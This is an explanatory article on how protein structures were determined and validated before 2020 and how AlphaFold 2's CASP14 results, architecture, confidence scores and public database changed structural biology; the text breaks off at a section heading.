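# How structural biology absorbed AlphaFold's protein structure predictions after 2021

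## How protein structures were determined and checked before 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A protein structure is a model of that shape, given as a list of coordinates for the atoms in the chain. For half a century structural biologists obtained these models by experiment, usually one protein at a time. In July 2021 the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) released AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. A year later a public database held more than 200 million of its predictions. Biologists already had methods for determining structures, an archive for storing them, and a set of checks for deciding when to believe them.

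Biologists want structures because a protein's shape largely determines what it does. An enzyme's structure shows the pocket where its reaction happens and the residues (the amino acids in the chain) that line it. A chemist can then design a molecule to block the pocket, and a geneticist can see whether a mutation falls in the tightly packed core or on the surface. Burley, Berman and colleagues (2017), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, found that about 73% of the experimental structures then public contained at least one ligand, a small molecule such as a drug or a cofactor. They also noted that proteins with similar sequences share similar structures and usually do similar jobs, so researchers can learn about many related proteins from one solved structure.

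### From gene to crystal

About 90% of those structures came from X-ray crystallography. Researchers first put the gene for the protein into bacteria or other cells, which then make large amounts of the protein, a step called expression. They purify the protein and mix it with many different solutions, hoping that in one of them the molecules will pack into an ordered crystal. Russo Krauss, Merlino and colleagues call crystallization the bottleneck of structure determination in *An Overview of Biological Macromolecule Crystallization* (2013).

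Proteins are lost at every stage. The Seattle Structural Genomics Center for Infectious Disease ran a pipeline for determining the structures of proteins from pathogens, and *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets* (Stacy, Begley and colleagues, 2011) reported its running totals. Of 4,178 cloned targets, 2,376 gave soluble protein, 1,483 reached high purity, 726 crystallized and 226 yielded an X-ray structure. The centre tried its purified proteins in four standard screens of 96 conditions each, but only half formed crystals, and only half of the crystals diffracted well enough to use. Another method produced 14 more structures, bringing the total to about 6% of cloned targets. Some of the rest were still in progress, so this figure slightly understates the success rate. The centre later reached 11% with proteins from a deadly free-living amoeba. According to *Naegleria fowleri*,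 the paper on that work, this was better than such pipelines usually managed.

The need for a crystal also limits what crystallography can show. The method adds up the scattering from a huge number of molecules in the same orientation. A flexible stretch of the protein sits differently in each molecule, so its signal blurs and the final map often has a gap there.

### The phase problem

In an X-ray beam a crystal produces a pattern of spots. Each spot records a scattered wave, which has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall relative to those of the other waves). To get from the spots to a picture of the molecule, crystallographers add the waves together. The density of electrons at a point (x, y, z) is

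$$\rho(x,y,z)=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{hkl}|F_{hkl}|\,e^{i\alpha_{hkl}}\,e^{-2\pi i(hx+ky+lz)}$$

where V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, the whole numbers h, k and l label a spot, |F| is the amplitude of its wave and α is the phase. The square root of a spot's intensity gives the amplitude. The detector does not record the phase at all. In a light microscope a lens recombines the scattered waves with their phases intact, but, as Hendrickson (2023), in *Facing the phase problem*, explains, no lens exists for hard X-rays.

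The loss is serious because phases carry most of the information about shape. Taylor's *Introduction to phasing* (2010) reproduces a well-known demonstration in which combining the amplitudes from a picture of a duck with the phases from a picture of a cat produces an image of a cat.

Max Perutz and John Kendrew first got around the problem for proteins by soaking crystals in solutions of heavy atoms such as mercury. A single mercury atom in a protein of 1,000 atoms changes the spot intensities by an average of about 25%, and crystallographers can use those changes to locate the mercury and then estimate the phases. One such crystal leaves two possible phases for each spot, so they generally needed a second, with a different heavy atom, to choose between them. Adding the heavy atom also had to leave the rest of the crystal unchanged. If the dimensions of a repeating unit 100 Å across (an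 ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) changed by 0.5%, the intensities would change by about 15%, which could hide the heavy atom's effect. Later crystallographers more often had bacteria build selenium into the protein in place of sulfur, then tuned the X-ray wavelength so that they could locate the selenium atoms from small differences between paired spots.

Molecular replacement avoids these extra experiments. If someone has already solved a similar protein, the crystallographer rotates and shifts that known structure inside the new crystal's repeating unit until it accounts for the measured pattern, then uses its phases as a starting point. Taylor's rule of thumb is that the two proteins should share more than 25% of their sequence and that their backbones should differ by less than 2 Å on average. By the late 2010s, according to *Long-wavelength macromolecular crystallography*,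 most crystal structures came from molecular replacement. The method fails when no sufficiently similar structure exists, a gap that AlphaFold's predictions later helped fill. The borrowed phases can also bias the new map toward the old structure.

### Building a model and checking it

Once the phases are known, the crystallographer computes a density map and builds a model into it, tracing the backbone and then fitting the side chains. Refinement software then adjusts the coordinates to match the diffraction data better. The improved model gives better phases, which give a clearer map, and the cycle repeats. The data alone are rarely enough. *Methods for Determining Structure*, a guide from RCSB PDB, the US arm of the Protein Data Bank (PDB), explains that researchers also rely on the known sequence and on standard bond lengths and angles. It describes the contents of the PDB, the public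 archive of experimental structures, as "a balanced mixture of experimental observation and knowledge-based modeling". An experimental structure is therefore partly an inference, and its reliability depends on how tightly the data constrain it.

Resolution is the usual guide to how precisely the atoms in a crystal structure can be located. It measures the finest detail in the diffraction pattern, in ångströms (Å), and smaller values are better. At about 1 Å, individual atoms are visible in the electron density map. At 3 Å or worse, only the general course of the chain is visible, and the crystallographer has to infer where the atoms lie. Most crystal structures have resolutions between these two values.

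The R-value measures how well the finished model reproduces the data. Software calculates the diffraction pattern that the model would give and compares the calculated amplitudes with the observed ones:

$$R=\frac{\sum\bigl|\,|F_{\text{obs}}|-|F_{\text{calc}}|\,\bigr|}{\sum|F_{\text{obs}}|}$$

A perfect fit gives an R-value of 0, and atoms placed at random give about 0.63. RCSB PDB's *Crystallographic Structure Factors and Electron Density, Resolution, and R-value* puts the typical value at about 0.20. Refinement adjusts the model to lower this value, and with enough freedom to move atoms, a crystallographer can fit noise. To guard against this, the crystallographer sets aside about 10% of the spots before refinement, refines against the other 90%, and then tests how well the model predicts the spots left out. The result, called R-free, is usually slightly higher than the R-value, at around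 0.26. A much wider gap suggests that the data don't support some of the detail in the model.

Both numbers describe the whole structure, so a misplaced loop or a ligand modelled where none exists hardly changes them. Reviewers therefore also check how well each residue fits the density map, whether bond lengths, bond angles and backbone twists fall within the ranges seen in well-determined proteins, and whether any atoms overlap. Kleywegt (2009), in *On vital aid*, argued that validation should be routine because crystallographers make mistakes. After the PDB began issuing a standard validation report with each new entry in 2014, Burley and colleagues found that depositors made major corrections to about a quarter of new submissions in response to the reports and to curators' comments. Since February 2008 crystallographers have also had to deposit their diffraction data, so that anyone can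 recheck or improve a model. Even so, many users without training in the methods took a PDB entry as the one true structure of the protein, a habit that *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* warns against.

### Cryo-EM and NMR

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) does not require a crystal. Researchers freeze the protein in a thin layer of glassy ice, take images of many thousands of individual molecules at different angles, and combine the images computationally into a three-dimensional density map. One map of the enzyme beta-galactosidase used more than 90,000 such images. Electron microscopes have lenses, so the phase problem does not arise in the same form, and researchers build an atomic model into the map much as crystallographers do. The method suits large assemblies that are hard to crystallize. Better detectors and software made its best maps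 comparable in detail to those from crystallography, and from 2016 the PDB received more new structures each year from electron microscopy than from NMR.

Researchers use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy to study proteins in solution. They place the protein in a strong magnetic field, probe it with radio waves and work out from the responses which atomic nuclei lie close together. They then compute shapes that satisfy these restraints. This normally produces a set of similar models, which differ most where there are few restraints, often because the chain is moving. NMR is the best of the three methods for flexible proteins, but it is limited to small and medium-sized ones because the signals from large proteins overlap.

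### Few structures, many sequences

The PDB opened in 1971 with a handful of crystal structures. By the end of 2020 it held 172,815 entries, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*. Many of these show the same protein with different ligands or mutations, and RCSB PDB counted only 64,559 distinct proteins from UniProtKB, a central catalogue of protein sequences. Sequencing was much faster. *PredPPCrys*, a paper on predicting which proteins will crystallize, reports that RefSeq, a similar catalogue, already held more than 32 million sequences in July 2013. Structural biologists added 4,899 new proteins to the PDB in 2020. At that rate, they would have needed about 6,500 years to determine structures for the sequences known in 2013, and the catalogues were still growing.

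Cost and time limited the pace of structure determination. RCSB PDB's *Impact* page gives an average cost of US$100,000 to regenerate a structure, and Helen Berman, who co-wrote the 2017 review, gave a range from $50,000 to more than $250,000 per entry. Both figures are rough estimates of what it would cost to replace the archive, not audited budgets. *TOPSAN*, a paper on annotating new structures, describes a long and painstaking process in which many individual steps took months.

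Funders responded with structural genomics, a set of international programmes that built production lines like the one in Seattle. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) traces the field to the widening gap between genomic and structural data. As part of their strategy, the programmes chose proteins from families in which nobody had yet solved a structure. The first structure in a family allows researchers to infer the overall fold of the other members (Chandonia and Brenner, *The Impact of Structural Genomics*). The programmes therefore relied on computation to extend each experimental result to related proteins.

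### Homology modelling and its reputation

In homology modelling, the modeller searches the PDB for a template, a protein with a sequence similar to the target's, and aligns the two sequences residue by residue. The modeller then uses the template's backbone for the new model, swaps in the correct side chains, builds loops where the template has no counterpart, and tries to refine the result.

The accuracy of a template-based model depended on the template. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, judged that models could rival experimental structures when the template's sequence was very similar to the target's. Good models were rare for proteins with no detectable relative in the PDB. An alignment error of a few residues would put the wrong amino acids in the active site of a model that still looked plausible.

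Experimentalists had good reasons to be cautious about computed models. Modellers had no measurements of the protein to test their models against, whereas crystallographers could use diffraction data held back from refinement. Users also could not easily tell a good model from a bad one. Moult and colleagues, modellers themselves, wrote that reliable estimates of accuracy were critical "if the structure modeling field is to be taken seriously". Improving existing models was still a weak point in 2018. *Evaluation of model refinement in CASP13* (Read, Sammito and colleagues, 2019) assessed 32 groups that attempted this in a trial that year, and only seven did better than a hypothetical entrant who returned the starting model unchanged.

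The PDB once accepted theoretical models alongside experimental ones, but in July 2002 it moved them out of the main archive, according to RCSB PDB. A workshop in November 2005 recommended ending such deposits, according to PDBj (2008), the archive's Japanese arm. The wwPDB, the international partnership that runs the archive, announced in its *2006 News* (2006) that from 15 October 2006 it would accept only coordinates "substantially determined by experimental measurements". This excluded homology models and all other purely computational models.

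The rule kept measured and computed structures apart so that users would know which they had, and was not simply a way for experimentalists to shut modellers out. Both groups took part in the workshop, and Moult, Fidelis and Burkhard Rost, who were organizing the main public test of prediction methods at the time, co-wrote its report. Purely computed models now go in a separate archive, *ModelArchive*, which accepts only models built without experimental input.

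### CASP

That public test was CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. It was designed to address an old problem in the field, that modellers who already know a structure can find a method that reproduces it. Experimentalists tell the organizers about unpublished structures they have solved or will soon solve, and the organizers release only the sequences. Prediction groups submit models before the structures become public, and independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures without knowing which group made which model.

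In the seventh round, held in 2006, 253 groups took part. Human teams usually had three weeks per target and automatic servers had 48 hours. Each group could submit up to five models but had to name its best. The largest suppliers of targets had the PDB hold their finished structures for three weeks while predictors worked. The organizers released 104 sequences and ended with 95 usable targets; they cancelled four because information leaked early. The rounds depended on laboratories being willing to cooperate. For the 2018 round, according to *Target highlights in CASP13*, 36 experimental groups from 14 countries offered 75 proteins and complexes.

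The main score is GDT_TS, the global distance test. Software lays the model over the experimental structure and finds the largest percentage of residues that it can bring within 1 Å of their true positions, using one atom of the backbone, the alpha carbon, to stand for each residue. It repeats the search for 2, 4 and 8 Å and takes the mean of the four percentages:

$$\text{GDT\_TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

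Suppose a protein has 200 residues, and the model places 80 of them within 1 Å, 120 within 2 Å, 160 within 4 Å and 190 within 8 Å. The percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 95, and the score is their average, 68.75 out of 100.

The older measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares every error before averaging, so one badly modeled stretch can dominate the result. In a 100-residue model with 90 residues off by 1 Å and a loose tail of 10 residues off by 20 Å, the root-mean-square deviation on that superposition is a poor 6.4 Å, while the GDT_TS is 90. Li, Schaeffer and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*, write that assessors adopted GDT_TS in 1998 because it tolerates such local errors. They also estimated the uncertainty in the score caused by protein flexibility, and found standard deviations of up to 0.3 points against crystal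 structures and 1.23 against NMR structures. A lead of a few tenths of a point may therefore not reflect a better model. The score also uses only alpha carbons, so a high value doesn't show whether the side chains in a drug-binding pocket are right. For the 2006 round, the crystallographer Randy Read, who assessed the most accurate models, added a test closer to laboratory needs by checking whether a model could be used to solve a crystal structure by molecular replacement.

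Over the first seven rounds of the CASP structure prediction experiment, the typical score for models built on middling templates roughly doubled. Models built without a template went from nearly random to impressive for some small proteins. Predictions of which residues touch each other in the folded chain showed little sign of progress, but Moult and colleagues kept the category because some predictors were convinced it would prove useful in the long run. Inferring which residues lie close together later became central to AlphaFold 2, which won the fourteenth round in November 2020 by a wide margin.

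## November 2020 to July 2021: AlphaFold 2's results, method and confidence scores

DeepMind had entered CASP once before, in 2018, when its first AlphaFold system led the field but produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. For the 2020 round, CASP14, the company built an entirely different system, which the assessors knew only as group 427. By August some of them found its models hard to believe. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were on the assessment team, recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that their fellow assessor Nick Grishin said either this group was close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow".

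### The CASP14 result

The organizers divided that year's proteins into 96 units for scoring, many of them single domains, which are compact parts of a protein that usually fold as a unit. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* that AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 out of 100. CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how far a group's model of a target lies above the average for all groups. AlphaFold 2's z-scores added up to 244.0, and the next group's to 90.8.

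*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method, after leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. AlphaFold 2's lead was largest on the targets where homology modelling could help least. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares groups by TM-score, a measure of overall similarity that runs from 0 to 1. On the 22 easiest targets, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.95 and David Baker's group at the University of Washington averaged 0.84. On the 23 targets with no detectable relative of known structure, the averages were 0.84 and 0.61.

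A score of 92.4 is close to the highest one could expect, because experimental structures contain errors of their own. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) put the practical limit at about 90 in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organizers' overview of the round. AlphaFold 2 scored above that on about two-thirds of the targets, and another group scored higher than AlphaFold 2 on only four. Results from later rounds are consistent with such a limit. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports a small gain in single-protein accuracy between 2020 and 2022 and almost no further gain by 2024.

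CASP uses few proteins, so DeepMind also tested the system on structures that entered the PDB after its training data ended. For 3,144 chains without a close relative in the training set, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This figure covers whole chains, including any errors in how domains are positioned relative to each other, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.96 Å from CASP.

DeepMind entered as a human team, so its researchers could intervene, but they did so on few targets. The interventions that mattered were on three targets and raised the average score by 1.14 points. One target was a viral RNA polymerase of 2,180 residues. DeepMind had trained the network on pieces of 256 residues, and when the team ran the whole chain through it, parts of the model came out nearly unfolded. The researchers predicted the protein in sections, then used those predictions as templates for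 the full chain. Later they retrained the network on pieces of 384 residues, which fixed the problem. By the end of the round the automatic system did as well as the system with human help, so DeepMind could run it on far more proteins than anyone could inspect.

### Where models and experiments disagreed

AlphaFold 2 did badly on a subunit of a bacterial flagellum, where its best GDT_TS was about 50. In the cell, many copies of this subunit interlock, and part of each copy fills a place in its neighbour's fold. Predictors received only the sequence of one copy. AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted a long sheet but set it at the wrong angle to the rest of the protein and gave it the wrong curl.

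The other two very low scores were for structures determined by NMR. For target T1029, NMR specialists found that AlphaFold 2's model fitted the measurements better than the experimentalists' own structure. When they reanalysed the data using the model as a guide, their new structure agreed with the model at a GDT_TS of 89. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that for target T1027, a protein in extensive motion, the experimental structure fitted the data better than the prediction did. AlphaFold 2 may have predicted one of the protein's less common shapes.

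Crystals cause smaller disagreements between models and experiments, because neighbouring molecules press on a protein's surface loops. Daniel Rigden, who assessed refinement in CASP14, examined 105 residues in stretches where the best models of seven targets differed from the crystal structures, and found that 64 were close to such contacts. In those places, the model may be closer than the crystal structure to the protein's shape in a cell. Before 2020 assessors could usually attribute a mismatch to an error in the model, but after CASP14 they also had to check the experiment.

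Target T1024 raised a different difficulty. This protein, LmrP, is a two-domain transporter that opens alternately to the inside and the outside of a bacterial cell. The team expected two shapes, but AlphaFold 2's first five predictions were almost identical. Changing the templates made little difference while the alignment contained thousands of related sequences, so the researchers cut it to 30 and sorted the templates into groups, which produced the alternative shape. Their third-ranked model matched the crystal structure best. A large ligand in the transporter's pore had held it open to the outside, which nobody could have worked out from the sequence.

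### Structures that the models helped to solve

Andrei Lupas's group tested Grishin's suspicion by entering Af1503, a receptor from a heat-loving microbe, as target T1100. No one had solved its structure, so no one could have copied it. Lupas (2020) told the CASP14 meeting that the group had X-ray data to 3.5 Å by 2010 but could not get phases by any approach, including molecular replacement and NMR structures of separate domains. The group then solved the structure by molecular replacement with AlphaFold 2's model, which scored about 80. The next best models, at around 55, had the right overall fold but too many local errors to make good search models.

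The organizers also passed AlphaFold 2 models to the laboratories behind seven targets that were still unsolved. According to *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-electron microscopy structure determination* (2021), the models helped to solve four of them, three from crystals and one from a cryo-EM map, and to improve one structure that was already complete. In another target, a model revealed that the experimentalists had assigned the wrong residues to a stretch of the density. The clue was a proline in a bend that only about one proline in 15 adopts. Some models from other groups would also have worked for the solved structures, but AlphaFold 2's were the most reliable.

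### From sequence to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 first uses standard programs to search several databases for proteins related to the target and line up their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment. One database, built for this purpose, covered 2.2 billion sequences. The alignment contains information about the protein's shape because residues that touch tend to evolve together. If a mutation makes one residue larger, the protein may stay stable only if a neighbouring residue becomes smaller, so the two positions vary together across many related proteins.

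AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when a typical position in the protein has fewer than about 30 aligned sequences, and having more than about 100 improves it little. When Jumper and colleagues left out two large sequence databases, drawn partly from environmental samples, the average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points. Scores for most targets barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

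A second search finds up to four proteins of known structure to serve as templates. Homology modelling depended on this step, but AlphaFold 2 can do without it. At CASP14 it lost little accuracy on targets without templates, and it could improve on good templates where they existed.

The alignment then enters the Evoformer, the largest part of the network, which maintains two tables. One has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue position. The other holds numerical features describing how each pair of residues in the target is related in space. Earlier methods reduced the alignment to a table of likely contacts and then discarded it. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* explains that the Evoformer instead keeps the alignment and revises both tables together.

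It does this in 48 successive blocks. Each block multiplies together the alignment columns for two positions and sums the result over all the sequences, which adds evidence of joint variation to that pair's entry in the pair table. The pair table in turn influences how the network processes the alignment. Much of the computation uses attention, which calculates for each entry a weighted average of information from other entries, with weights computed from the entries themselves.

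The pair table also has to describe a structure that can exist in three dimensions. If residue A lies 5 Å from B, and B lies 6 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 Å apart. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for A and C using the entries that connect each of them to a third residue. This design makes consistent distances easier to learn but doesn't guarantee them.

The structure module converts the tables into coordinates. It represents the backbone of each residue as a rigid triangle of three atoms. All the triangles start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module rotates and shifts them into place over eight rounds that use the same learned weights, according to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*. Its calculations do not depend on the orientation of the whole protein. The module is allowed to break the chain during these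 rounds, because joining neighbouring residues too early would stop distant parts from moving independently. The network also predicts the side-chain angles. Finally, a conventional physics program adjusts the atoms slightly to remove clashes and repair bonds, which does not make the model measurably more accurate.

The network then feeds its output back in as input and runs again, a step called recycling. Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks to see how a structure develops. They followed four passes, which gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. The two domains of LmrP took shape within the first few blocks. ORF8, a small coronavirus protein with few known relatives, rearranged several times and needed almost the full depth of the network.

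AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a 384-residue protein, and about two hours for one of 2,500 residues. These times exclude the database search.

### Training on the PDB and on predictions

DeepMind trained the network on PDB structures released up to 30 April 2018. For each one the network made a prediction, and the training procedure adjusted its weights to reduce the error. The main measure of error compares the two structures from the viewpoint of every residue in turn. Suppose residue k has orientation R and position t in the prediction, and hats mark the same quantities in the experimental structure. The error in atom j as seen from residue k is

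$$d_{kj}=\left\lVert R_k^{-1}(x_j-t_k)-\hat R_k^{-1}(\hat x_j-\hat t_k)\right\rVert$$

where x is the atom's position. In words, one lays the two structures on top of each other so that residue k matches exactly, then measures how far apart the two copies of atom j are. Training reduces the average of these distances over all residues and atoms, with a cap on large ones. The measure also penalizes mirror images, which a comparison of internal distances alone would miss.

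In another training task, the program hid or changed some residues in the alignment and the network had to restore them, which rewarded it for learning how positions vary together.

Far fewer protein structures than sequences were known, so DeepMind also used the network's own predictions as training data. A first trained version predicted structures for 355,993 sequences. DeepMind kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from them and 25% from the PDB. Training the new network to reproduce these predictions from the same inputs would have gained little, so DeepMind gave it only cropped proteins and reduced alignments, and it had to predict the same structures from less information. This considerably improved accuracy. The method also depended on the first network's confidence scores to identify good predictions.

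The initial training run took about a week on 128 cores of Google's machine-learning chips, and fine-tuning took about four more days. These times exclude earlier designs and failed experiments.

### How the network learns to predict its own accuracy

AlphaFold 2's main confidence score is a prediction of another score, the local distance difference test (lDDT). Unlike GDT_TS, lDDT compares distances within each structure, so software never needs to superimpose the two. For residue i, take every other residue whose alpha carbon lies within 15 Å of its own in the experimental structure, and call this set S. Then compare each distance in the model, d, with the corresponding experimental distance:

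$$\text{lDDT}_i=\frac{100}{4\,|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i}\;\sum_{c\in\{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}}\mathbf{1}\bigl(|d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij}|<c\bigr)$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and the model has 10 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. The percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 100, and the residue's lDDT is their average, 77.5. The full lDDT uses all atoms except hydrogen, but AlphaFold 2 predicts the version above, which uses only alpha carbons.

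During training the experimental structure is available, so software can compute the true lDDT of every residue in the network's prediction. A small additional network takes the structure module's final features for that residue and spreads probability over 50 bins, each two points wide. Training rewards it for putting probability in the bin that contains the true score. For a new protein nobody has the true score, and the program reports the average of the distribution:

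$$\text{pLDDT}_i=\sum_{b=1}^{50}p_{ib}\,v_b$$

where p is the probability given to a bin and v is the bin's midpoint. If the network gives 60% to a score of 95, 30% to 85 and 10% to 65, the pLDDT is 57 + 25.5 + 6.5 = 89. This is an expected score for the residue's surroundings. It does not mean that the residue has an 89% chance of being correct.

*AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the slides of DeepMind's conference talk, reported that the median gap between a chain's predicted lDDT (pLDDT) and its actual lDDT at CASP14 was 3.3 points. A larger test used 10,795 chains released after the training data. The best-fit line of actual against predicted scores had a slope of 0.997, so on average each extra point of pLDDT matched about one extra point of actual lDDT. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounted for a little under 60% of the variation in accuracy between chains.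 It was a good guide overall, but an individual protein's accuracy could still differ from its predicted score.

Independent methods for judging the accuracy of models did much worse when the models were AlphaFold's. Early in the pandemic, CASP's participants modelled ten coronavirus proteins and needed to choose the best model of each. Experimentalists later solved two of the structures and found that AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate. Only one independent method had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein. Many of the methods favoured models that resembled the other entries, which put a model much better than the rest at a disadvantage because it resembled few of them.

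Millán, Keegan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement*, found that predicted models were substantially more useful to crystallographers for phasing when software used reliable error estimates to give uncertain atoms less weight.

Jumper and colleagues also warned against relying too heavily on pLDDT. For ORF8, the team had tried several alignments and model variants and preferred those with the highest confidence. This worked, but someone who tries enough variants will eventually find one that scores well by chance. A low pLDDT also does not always mean that the prediction failed, because some stretches of protein have no fixed structure.

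### Predicted aligned error and a protein with two domains

pLDDT has a blind spot that follows from its definition. It considers only neighbours within 15 Å, and in a protein with two domains, most of a residue's neighbours belong to its own domain. Each domain can therefore score well while the model places one wrongly against the other.

After CASP14 DeepMind fine-tuned the network to estimate errors between pairs of residues as well. The resulting score, predicted aligned error (PAE), uses the same comparison as the training error above. Align the predicted and true structures on residue i, and measure the distance between the predicted and true positions of residue j's alpha carbon. The network does not have the true structure, so it spreads probability over 64 bins of possible error, up to about 32 Å, and the program reports the average:

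$$\text{PAE}_{ij}=\sum_{b=1}^{64}q_{ijb}\,e_b$$

Here q is the probability of a bin and e is the error at its midpoint. The result is a square table of values in ångströms, where lower is better. Aligning on i and measuring at j can give a different value from aligning on j and measuring at i. The program uses the same probabilities to compute pTM, an estimate of the TM-score for the whole prediction. A later variant, ipTM, provides a similar estimate for complexes.

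An imaginary protein of 300 residues has two domains, one from residue 1 to 150 and the other from 151 to 300. Its pLDDT is above 90 throughout. The PAE is about 2 Å within each domain but about 20 Å between them. In a viewer, the model looks like a single rigid object, with the second domain resting against the first.

If the real angle between the domains differs from the model's by 30° and the structures are aligned on a residue in the first domain, a residue in the second domain 40 Å from the hinge will be misplaced by 2 × 40 × sin 15°, or about 21 Å. Its neighbours move with it, so its distances to them are unchanged and its lDDT stays high unless it lies near the domain boundary. The two confidence scores are therefore consistent, because pLDDT estimates the accuracy of local distances and PAE estimates the error in a residue's position after alignment on another residue.

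A user can conclude that the fold of each domain is probably right and treat the model as two separate structures. The user has no good reason to trust the predicted angle between the domains, the contacts where they appear to meet or the shape of any pocket between them. The user also can't conclude that the protein is flexible, because the domains might sit in one fixed arrangement that the network failed to find.

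LmrP is close to this case, except that pLDDT dipped in the segment linking its domains. The original system predicted both domains well but misplaced them relative to each other, so its best model of the whole chain had a TM-score of only 0.68. The submitted outward-facing model scored 0.93. PAE was not yet available, and the team suspected a problem when the network's separate distance predictions included contacts between the domains that were missing from its predicted structure.

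### Seven months with only an outline

DeepMind presented its method at the CASP14 conference on 1 December 2020. Its slides named the databases, sketched how the alignment and pair tables exchanged information, and described a structure module that produced coordinates directly. DeepMind also used the slides to promise a peer-reviewed paper and say that it was working on broad access. The slides were not detailed enough for another group to rebuild the system. In May 2021, Lupas and colleagues still had to piece together their account from the talk and other experts' opinions.

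CASP expects speakers to describe their methods as fully as they would in a published paper. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that DeepMind's presentation fell short of this and that the delay in publishing the full method caused controversy, though CASP had no power to demand code. They doubted that the delay did much harm. DeepMind had also been slow to publish its full method after CASP13 and had released no code, yet by 2020 other groups had overtaken that system and public servers performed about as well as it had.

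Minkyung Baek, Baker and their colleagues did not wait for DeepMind to publish its method. They used ideas from DeepMind's talk to build RoseTTAFold, a network with three tracks, one each for the sequence alignment, the distances between residues and the coordinates. Information passes among all three as the network runs, whereas AlphaFold 2 builds coordinates only after the Evoformer has finished a pass. The group reported accuracy approaching AlphaFold 2's, used the network to predict protein complexes directly from their sequences, and made it available on a public server.

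*Science* published RoseTTAFold on 15 July 2021. On the same day, *Nature* published the full account of AlphaFold 2 and DeepMind released its code. With only an outline of AlphaFold 2's method and a demonstration that the problem was tractable, one of the field's strongest laboratories had come close to matching it in under eight months. Most users of protein structures had no such laboratory and had to wait until they could run the programs.

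Kryshtafovych and colleagues also thought that the other CASP groups together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but were split into many small competing teams, an arrangement that US grants in particular encouraged.

### Whether AlphaFold 2 solved the folding problem

At the close of the CASP14 conference, John Moult, one of CASP's founders, declared the structure prediction problem solved for single protein chains. In print, the organizers made the slightly narrower claim that it was solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins". Critics answered that the protein folding problem had always meant more than predicting the final shape.

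Part of their objection was that AlphaFold 2 normally relies on the sequences of a protein's evolutionary relatives, while a real protein folds without them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that on CASP14's hardest targets the best models were no less accurate when the alignments contained few related sequences. In DeepMind's larger test, however, accuracy declined when alignments had fewer than about 30 sequences, so the dependence had shrunk but not disappeared. Some predictions from a single sequence were still highly accurate.

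The network also seems to have learned something about protein structure that does not come from the alignment. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* describes a test in which researchers gave AlphaFold candidate structures from CASP14 but no information about how residues had evolved together. Its confidence scores were better at identifying good candidates than any of the specialized methods entered in that round. However, judging a supplied structure is easier than finding one, and the network may still rely on the alignment to find the right region to search.

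The deeper objection was that AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how the protein folds into it. In 1968 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 residues could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Many researchers inferred that every protein must follow a specific route encoded in its sequence, and that a solution would have to include the route. The organizers thought this inference was mistaken. Energy falls progressively as a protein folds, which guides the chain without a fixed route, and biochemists have designed many proteins that fold even though no one specified a pathway.

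That reply shows why a program can predict structures without modelling folding pathways. It does not address how quickly a given protein folds, which partly folded forms it passes through or why it sometimes misfolds. AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures cannot supply this information because they begin with every residue at one point and pass through broken chains, which no real protein does.

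AlphaFold 2's treatment of bound metals also shows how much its method differs from a physical simulation. In CASP14 it accurately placed the residues around zinc atoms and haem groups, although its calculation included neither. A simulation without the zinc would lack the force that holds those residues together, but AlphaFold 2 had learned from the PDB how such proteins are usually arranged. Its predictions are therefore useful to someone who wants the structure of a binding site, but they do not explain what keeps the site in shape.

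Lupas and colleagues considered much of the argument semantic. They accepted that AlphaFold 2 could deduce the structures of most proteins that fold, given access to the sequence and structure databases. They also listed questions it left open, including how a protein reaches its structure, changes shape in response to conditions and recognizes its partners.

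## July 2021 to 2023: How 200 million predictions reached their users

On 22 July 2021, a week after releasing AlphaFold 2's code, DeepMind opened the AlphaFold Database with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI). The free website let biologists look up predicted structures without running the program. It started with 365,198 predictions, about twice the number of experimental structures in the PDB. They covered proteins from humans, mice and 19 other much-studied organisms.

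### From 21 organisms to a million species

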